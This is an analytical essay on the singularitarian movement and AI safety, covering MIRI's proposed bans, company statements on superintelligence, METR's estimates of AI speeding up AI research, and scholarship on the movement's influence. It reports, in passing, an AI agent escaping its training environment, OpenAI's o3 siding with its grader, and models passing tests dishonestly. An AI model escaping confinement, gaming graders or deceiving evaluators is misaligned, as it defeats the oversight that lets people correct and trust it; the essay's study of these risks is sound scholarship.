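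The basement has not disappeared, though. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model to a third every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take

$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^5} \approx 410$$

chips in five years, and two in ten. Yudkowsky saw this problem and wanted the cap to fall over time. But a low enough cap would require inspectors in ordinary offices and homes, so a ban on large clusters buys time without settling the matter.

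In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning to support far-reaching restrictions. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods, a position close to Bill Joy's relinquishment.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI through training and do not really choose its goals. Evolution "trained" human beings to seek food rich in energy, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be related to its training in some equally unpredictable way, and to leave no room for people. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution is a poor comparison, because developers can test a model in many situations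 and retrain it when they dislike what they see. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk, complained that it relies on a sudden leap in ability but barely argues for one. Hanson had made the same complaint in 2008. If abilities rise gradually, developers have time to test and retrain models as MacAskill describes, although a model that recognises a test may still pass it dishonestly.

MIRI's leaders still want humanity to develop superintelligence eventually. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if we never did. Soares and Yudkowsky want people to become more intelligent first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then to let these smarter people work out how to build a safe AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky had predicted that mind-copying would be possible in about 2040, which he considered much too late.

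### The companies and the "gentle singularity"

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, whose only goal is to build safe superintelligence, with no other product planned first. The Singularity Institute had a similar plan in 2000, but it was funded by Brian Atkins's donations, while Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars. In 2025, Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs. By Yudkowsky's original definition, people at these companies who work on superintelligence and think it is desirable are singularitarians, though few of them use the word.

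Sam Altman set out his hopes in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." But he thought the singularity would happen "bit by bit", as people got used to each new wonder and then demanded the next. He expected systems that could work out new ideas to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful work in the world to arrive in 2027. He called the help that AI already gave AI researchers a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. In time, he expected robots to build more robots and data centres to build other data centres.

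Altman wanted developers to solve the alignment problem first, by making sure that AI systems act on what people collectively want in the long run, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not explain what should happen if superintelligence was ready before the alignment problem was solved. His predictions about timing have held up well so far. By November 2026 an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an imaginary machine that dismantles the solar system to solve the same problem.

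### Effective accelerationism

Some advocates thought even Altman was too cautious. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a parody of effective altruism. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. His company, Extropic, designs chips for AI.

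Verdon and his allies argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that intelligence is the most powerful one. They conclude that a civilization should grow, use more energy and spread into space. They see markets as a kind of intelligence that no regulator can match, much as Max More did in the 1990s. They also think that safety rules would put AI under the control of a few companies and governments, an outcome they fear more than AI itself.

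The worry about concentrated power is serious, since power would be highly concentrated in a world with Yudkowsky's inspectors. The appeal to physics is much weaker. Even if the universe tends towards minds that use more energy, people can still ask whether that is good for them and resist it, just as they keep buildings from falling down. The founders also professed no particular loyalty to biological life in their early manifesto, so an outcome in which machines do all the growing would be consistent with it.

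The investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had used the same argument from preventable deaths in the 1990s. That summer, Andreessen had also argued that AI will not want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and did not evolve to compete. *Creating Friendly AI* had made the same case against an AI revolt, but Andreessen left out its example of a theorem prover that kills everyone without wanting to.

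### People who would accept a successor

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent modern reinforcement learning, thinks humanity should prepare for machines to succeed it. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec's advice to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Defending this view on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, he argued that humanity has no single government or agreed plan, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring or as strangers, and he would prefer people to be proud of them.

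If Sutton's premises are true, succession will probably happen, but that alone is no reason to welcome or hasten it. Sutton welcomes it because he believes designed minds are a great new stage in the history of the universe. People who do not share this belief could accept all four premises and conclude that humanity urgently needs the agreed plan it lacks.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, is more selective about what should succeed humanity. He hopes for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would at least have to be conscious and keep discovering new kinds of value. He thinks the present race is likely to produce something unworthy, so he supports international controls on AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky was willing to consider extinction a shared goal for humanity if it produced something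 better, but he set no such conditions on what would replace humanity.

### David Wood

David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, still calls himself a singularitarian. He thinks that AI more capable than people could arrive within a few decades, that the results could be wonderful or catastrophic, and that people can influence which. In *The Singularity Principles* (2022) he recommends 21 rules for developing dangerous technologies. Some of them conflict with the movement's original rules. One is to "question desirability", which Yudkowsky's mailing list of 1999 had banned its members from discussing. Another is to halt development if anyone fails to uphold the principles, which is the opposite of Nonsuppression.

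The main positions of 2000 have all survived, but several have changed hands.

| Position | Around 2000 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence soon, before someone less careful does | Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute | Leading AI companies, some of which now also ask for limits |
| Give up the research | Joy | Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI |
| Trust markets and resist state control | More and many Extropians | Effective accelerationists |
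| Welcome machines as humanity's heirs | Moravec | Sutton, and Faggella if the machines are worthy |
| Go ahead only when it is safe enough | Leitl | Wood |

### How much AI speeds up AI research

These disagreements became more urgent in November 2026, when outsiders first measured the start of something like Good's feedback loop from inside a leading company. The nonprofit evaluator METR had placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

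Using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speed-up.

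The tasks behind these scores mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool kept its improvements secret for the same reason.

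Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If larger runs normally supply a third of it and their growth has not changed, software has to improve

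$$\frac{2 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = 2.5$$

times as fast to double the total. If they supply half, the answer is 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by about $2.5^2 \approx 6$ to $3^2 = 9$ times. Cotra allows for the easiest discoveries running out and arrives at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve, but people judge this badly. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, programmers thought that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

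Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that this kind of reasoning gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing them. He uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research computing}^{0.45}.$$

Increasing labour alone fivefold speeds up progress about 2.4 times. But if computing for research grows in step with labour, increasing both 2.4 times has the same effect. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training does not rule this out, because it does not cover computing for experiments. If he is right, governments could slow progress considerably by restricting computing power for research.

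### What this shows about Good's loop

Good imagined a machine that could design its successor without human help. At Anthropic, AI does much of the work, but people still direct the research and the company keeps adding chips. METR's result therefore shows that AI can speed up the improvement of AI, which Good's argument requires, but not that each improvement will make the next one come sooner.

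Two hypothetical futures show why one year's data cannot settle this. Both start from METR's doubled pace. In one, the pace doubles again each time developers make as much progress as they used to make in two years. In the other, each discovery is so much harder than the last that the pace stays the same.

| Months from now | Old years of progress if the pace keeps doubling | Old years of progress if it stays doubled |
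|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 3 |
| 21 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 24 | No limit | 4 |

The two columns are identical for the first year. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" of compounding growth reaches superintelligence within a year, while a pace that doubled once and never rose again would be remarkable but not an intelligence explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three stages. Better AI does more research work, more work produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He learned only a little about the second from them, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the loop later. Some better methods may also work only in larger models, which would slow progress if the supply of chips stopped growing.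 He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but he has raised his estimate of an explosion only moderately.

The findings weaken Hanson's 1998 argument that rising difficulty normally cancels such gains, as it had in chip design. At Anthropic, productivity seems to have risen faster than difficulty, at least for a year. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration in the next year.

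Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if AI has doubled the pace of progress or the company expects it to. Cotra thought METR's findings already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

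### Bans and limits at the end of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed the bill, and Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

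The objection points to a real difficulty, because a ban on superintelligence has to stop a project before the superintelligence exists. Lawmakers must therefore forbid systems that show some earlier sign of it, and today's systems may already show that sign. MIRI would avoid this problem by restricting chips and large training runs, whatever the resulting models can do. These restrictions would be easier to enforce, but they would also stop many harmless projects.

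The companies were meanwhile arguing about who should be in charge once superintelligence exists. *Axios* reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. It also quoted earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke in favor of human control without naming Anthropic. Amodei told *Newsweek* it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but *Axios* stood by its story. Amodei distinguished an AI that drives a car from one that governs a society, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

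Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for millions of decisions about loans, medicine or policing, which together make up much of government. Still, opinion has moved a long way since 1999, when Yudkowsky openly planned for a machine to secretly take charge of the world. The head of an AI company now considers it damaging for people even to think he would approve of a machine taking charge.

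On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still call it imperative to build smarter AI. But they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where it was training. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

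The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Fourteen days is far shorter than the thirty years Yudkowsky thought safety research might need, but the wait interrupts the feedback loop at the point that matters most to him.

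OpenAI's suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of training. If the model gives the correct next word (or part of a word) the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help that publishing them gave competitors.

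Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought that perplexity missed much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The score does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more of it. That would be awkward, because OpenAI's o3 had learned to side with its grader during reinforcement learning.

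Ivanov estimated how much such a limit might achieve in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into everything else.

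## How scholars judge the movement's influence on AI safety

Much of the evidence for the movement's influence comes from participants, such as Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's account of how he changed his mind. Outside scholars who study the movement's forums, funders and archives mostly find a strong influence, while others who count safety researchers' papers find a great deal of work that singularitarians seem to have influenced very little. Both groups may be right, because they often mean different things by "AI safety".

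### A community with its own forums and prizes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the people behind the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say a community has grown up since the early 2000s around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

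"Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" examines four activities that, in its account, hold the AI safety community together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, safety research, and prize competitions. It illustrates the result with an imaginary computer science student who gets their concern about AI, their career and much of their evidence from this one community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. After taking a job building language models at a technology company, the student still reads safety papers that members post on the same forums.

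Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded many organisations and research and media projects that spread these ideas. FTX went bankrupt that year and the fund closed. The community kept going, as Ahmed and colleagues observe, so it evidently did not depend on a single donor.

This plausibly explains how a set of beliefs can spread without anyone directing it. We cannot infer from it how much safety research happens elsewhere, because this community is prominent in all four activities, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out other communities. The UC Santa Cruz Science & Justice Research Center (2025) announced a May 2025 talk by Ahmed on the subject by asking how AGI went from "a niche thought experiment" to something policymakers treat as inevitable. The community contributed to that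 change, but policymakers had also used ChatGPT by then.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped the baggage of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One possible drawback was a lack of outside criticism, which Karnofsky had for years mistaken for a sign that experts had strong objections.

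*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with two neighbouring fields and found that each of the three arose from a different fear. Safety researchers worried about extinction, partly because of older concerns about a "technological singularity" and partly because machine learning was spreading into critical infrastructure. Fairness researchers worried about inequality, especially after journalists investigated software that courts used in decisions about pretrial detention. Designers of robots and vehicles that work around people worried about accidents, and inherited methods from ergonomics and control engineering. On this account, singularitarian ideas influenced only one of several groups trying to stop AI from hurting people.

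The fear is also older than the movement. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* draws on Ahmed's work but traces the fear to Wiener's 1960 article.

### From expansion to existential risk

In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier traces how transhumanists changed their picture of the future, using mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. Of the three futures she finds, the Promethean rests on the hope that technology will free the individual from every limit, the spontaneous on the hope that markets will organise knowledge better than any planner, and the scalar on the hope that people can rationally add up everyone's interests over the long term. More's Extropian principles combine the first two, while Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" is a clear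 case of the third. Taillandier says that these ideas partly conflict, although all belong to the liberal tradition.

Another of her essays, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, takes the first half of its title from More's best-known principle. The essay covers both utopian visions and warnings of catastrophe. It treats preventing extinction as one more transhumanist story about the future, in which people must protect intelligence and civilisation so that both can keep developing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fit this account well, since neither gave up hope of a superintelligent future when they began to warn about it.

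*Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by Bell and Taillandier, begins its history much earlier, with the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal in the 1920s. Both were socialists who hoped to remake human biology and settle space. Over the following decades, transhumanism moved from Britain to the United States and from socialism to several kinds of liberalism, and its hopes shifted from biology towards computers. Bell and Taillandier drew on published writings and archives, including the Extropians' mailing list.

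Bostrom disagreed sharply with More, who wanted markets to replace the state. Bostrom thought states had to cooperate against existential risks, because nobody can learn from an extinction by trial and error and because markets pay little for safety that only later generations will enjoy. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty. Yudkowsky applied the same principle in 2023 when he called for airstrikes on rogue data centres.

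Bell and Taillandier connect Bostrom's arguments to more than $300 million in spending on AI safety since 2015. As historians of ideas, they can show who read whom and which arguments funders repeated. Their method is less informative about the thousands of safety engineers who have never published their views on humanity's future.

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes much further, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and regarding the turn to safety as a strategy for making radical technologies respectable. She cites a 2002 paper in which James Hughes advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute was telling donors that a small gift could hardly do more good anywhere else, much as effective altruists would later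 argue for their own causes. In 2018, Nate Soares still wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to humanity being wiped out by it.

There is good evidence that the goals stayed the same, but much weaker evidence that the fear was a disguise. Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists wanted a better public image, but he criticized the institute and did not direct it. Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, spent years publicly rejecting the institute's case, which is hard to explain if global poverty was only ever a stepping stone. Gleiberman wrote that effective altruists considered it wrong-headed to ban or halt work on superintelligence. But she names Yudkowsky as one of the thinkers the movement formed around, and he had asked governments to do that in March 2023, a month before the date on her paper.

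### The TESCREAL argument

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the word "TESCREAL", according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (here very close to Extropianism), rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations are trying to build AGI, and trace the motive to Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

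Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises a study based on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The study divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to change the population over generations, and declined in the 1970s. The second emerged in the 1990s, when biotechnology seemed to offer ways of improving people within a single generation.

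Gebru and Torres think the seven views belong together because the views share origins and many members, and those members expect either utopia or apocalypse. Gebru and Torres also argue that the leading figures show the prejudices of the old eugenicists, including a preoccupation with IQ, and that the views have enormous influence in the technology industry, with tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires.

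The claim about ancestry is partly right. Haldane attacked eugenicists who used bad biology to justify racial and economic inequality, but he still wanted to prevent the birth of the "inevitably inefficient one per cent". Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist too. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, extends the charge to the fear of extinction. It criticises *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan's 424-page history of that fear, for never using the word "eugenics", although the eugenics movement was preoccupied with human extinction.

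However, Singularitarianism has a second intellectual source. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion came out of his work on computers and does not depend on any view about who should have children. The same is true of Wiener's warning about machines with the wrong purpose. The idea of superintelligence reached the Extropians' mailing list alongside the older hope of improving human beings, but neither idea depends on the other.

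Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of the history, that nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers normally test a product against its intended uses, and nobody can list all the uses of such a system. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with well-defined purposes. They also argue that talking about extinction lets AI companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do. The point about testing is surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's view that nobody knows how to build AGI safely.

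### What shared members and origins can prove

In a reply in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan accepts that the label has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything about AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Having a name for these shared assumptions helps people who are new to them understand the disagreement.

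Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat people who share the premises of a conversation as if they shared its conclusions. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle the galaxy. Specialists on transhumanism agree that it is divided. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls it "a distinctly schismatic discourse" and points out that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict More's central beliefs.

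Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore wants policies similar to Yudkowsky's, despite considering the whole bundle dangerous. Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both in the bundle but want opposite policies. Whether someone belongs to the bundle is therefore a poor guide to what they think governments should do about AI.

This reply is less effective against the careful version of the thesis. Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, notes that the paper is about the ideologies driving the race, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies. Disagreements among believers cannot refute that. A better test is whether companies would have pursued AGI without these ideas. That is hard to answer because the effect of the introductions and donations behind DeepMind and OpenAI is uncertain.

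Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. That is largely right. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. But values matter more if the risk is very small, because a longtermist may still make reducing it the top priority when others would rather spend the money on malaria.

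An idea's ancestry, like its resemblance to religion, cannot settle whether it is true, but it can suggest where to look for mistakes. Eugenicists often ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and singularitarians often write as though all possible minds could be ranked the same way. That assumption deserves suspicion, but critics still have to show that it is wrong or that the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on it.

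### "Whose Safety?"

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, draw on the TESCREAL argument and Ahmed's idea of an epistemic community to argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people because of the field's intellectual roots. To test how the field treats such harm, they had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025.

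The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, none made it central, and none named Black communities.

Those numbers show a real gap, but part of it comes from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in one category, and discrimination belonged to "ethics", so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally not have counted as safety. Race is also a rare subject throughout machine learning. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of them appeared at three ethics conferences. That leaves about 114 among the 67,582 papers at the other seven conferences, or 0.17%. At the same rate, one would expect

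$$0.0017 \times 2{,}182 \approx 4$$

such papers in safety, where there were none. The shortfall is therefore small in absolute terms, and the study cannot tell whether eugenics, the habits of computer scientists or the classification rules caused it.

AI companies' safety policies are a better sign of the movement's influence. Scholars observe that most set thresholds for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Weapons and cyberattacks are familiar national security concerns, but loss of control is the danger that singularitarians spent years trying to get others to take seriously.

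### Safety research outside the movement

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give a very different account, based on published research. They found 2,666 papers by searching two large databases for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and another 117 by following references from eleven influential papers. After reading and filtering, they kept 383.

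Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted AI safety papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its inputs. The least common was "undesirable behaviour". Their two prominent examples concern whether a rational machine would let people correct it and what happens when a machine can modify its own code, which are the questions closest to the singularitarians' work. They conclude that AI safety continues older engineering traditions, and they worry that identifying the field with extinction risk will drive away people who could help.

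Their method makes that conclusion likely, though. A search for "robust" finds many papers on image classification whose authors may never have considered themselves part of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review leaves out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The movement's influence should be strongest in those places. The search also closed on 1 November 2023, before much of the research on today's language models. The review shows that a large body of useful safety research can be done without singularitarian ideas, but it cannot show how much those ideas matter to people who work on preventing an AI takeover.

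The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* why such counts are hard to compare. The simplest definition of AI safety would include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they find that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were narrower. Work on biased hiring software is AI safety under the simple definition but may belong to another field under a narrower one.

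### Who writes papers with whom

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had only recently learned that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were different things when he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes him as saying he had discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors, from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the selected papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

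They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. For comparison, the network contains 1,233 authors who wrote only about safety and 1,003 who wrote only about ethics. If these specialists chose one another at random, the share would be about

$$\left(\frac{1233}{2236}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1003}{2236}\right)^2 \approx 0.51.$$

Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels many times and found that chance could not plausibly explain the result. Contact between the fields depends on very few people. 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between them, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raises the share of collaborations that stay within one field to 90.7%.

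The divide is less complete than it appears from these figures. The other 2,328 authors, just over half the network, had published on both subjects or used the vocabulary of both. Many researchers evidently move between the topics, even if the specialists rarely work together.

The three counts start from such different definitions that none of them can correct the others.

| Study | What counted as safety | Material | Safety papers |
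|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Research with a clear motive of making AI safe, including robustness to bad data | Mainly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 | 383 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Papers matching some of 114 safety terms and none of 102 ethics terms, after a language model's check | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed |
| Silva and Oduro | Work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 |

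### What a network can say about descent

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write together. Separate origins would explain this, but so would different methods, employers or politics. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and say that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned the two men's concerns into a technical agenda. They base this history on their reading of the literature, and their network does not test it. Some of the links they draw are only resemblances. For instance, they connect research on unwanted side effects to Bostrom's paperclip example, but Weld and Etzioni had already written about software agents with harmful side effects in 1994.

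Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because it is good evidence that two people worked together, but it is poor evidence of where they got their ideas. Someone who took up AI safety after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story would have no link to him in the network. The network also includes only researchers who published at the chosen conferences, and for most of its history the movement published on mailing lists, blogs and its own websites.

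Citations can show that an author knew an earlier work, and their dates can rule out some lines of influence. But people also cite books to disagree with them, so counting citations would make Gebru and Torres's attack on transhumanist writers look like a sign of those writers' success. Others cite *Superintelligence* in an opening paragraph to explain why a problem matters, then do work they would have done anyway. And people may not cite ideas they picked up from a friend or a forum. A historian could learn more by choosing one technique, such as training from human preferences, and comparing its inventors' references with their earlier letters, posts and drafts.

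### How people came to the field

A simpler way to judge the movement's influence would be to ask safety researchers how they got started, but many interviews cover other topics. The standard questions in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, are about beliefs, beginning with whether human-level AI will arrive and what the first one will look like. If most participants gave the same answers as Yudkowsky, that would show agreement but wouldn't establish influence, because they might have reached the same view by watching the technology improve.

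Even a survey about careers could mislead if its organisers recruited people through the movement's own forums. Suppose that 30% of safety researchers entered the field through those forums, and that half of them answer the survey, compared with a tenth of everyone else. The share of respondents who came through the forums would then be

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 68\%,$$

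more than twice the true figure. Drawing the sample from conference authors would reduce this bias but miss people who work at companies and never publish, so a good survey would also need staff lists from the main laboratories.

The wording also affects who counts as a descendant of the movement. A researcher might count because she truthfully says she first heard of AI risk on LessWrong, even if she was already studying machine learning and would have joined a safety team after ChatGPT came out. Another researcher who never visited the site, but whose job depended on a grant from someone who had, would not count, although he probably owes the movement more than she does.
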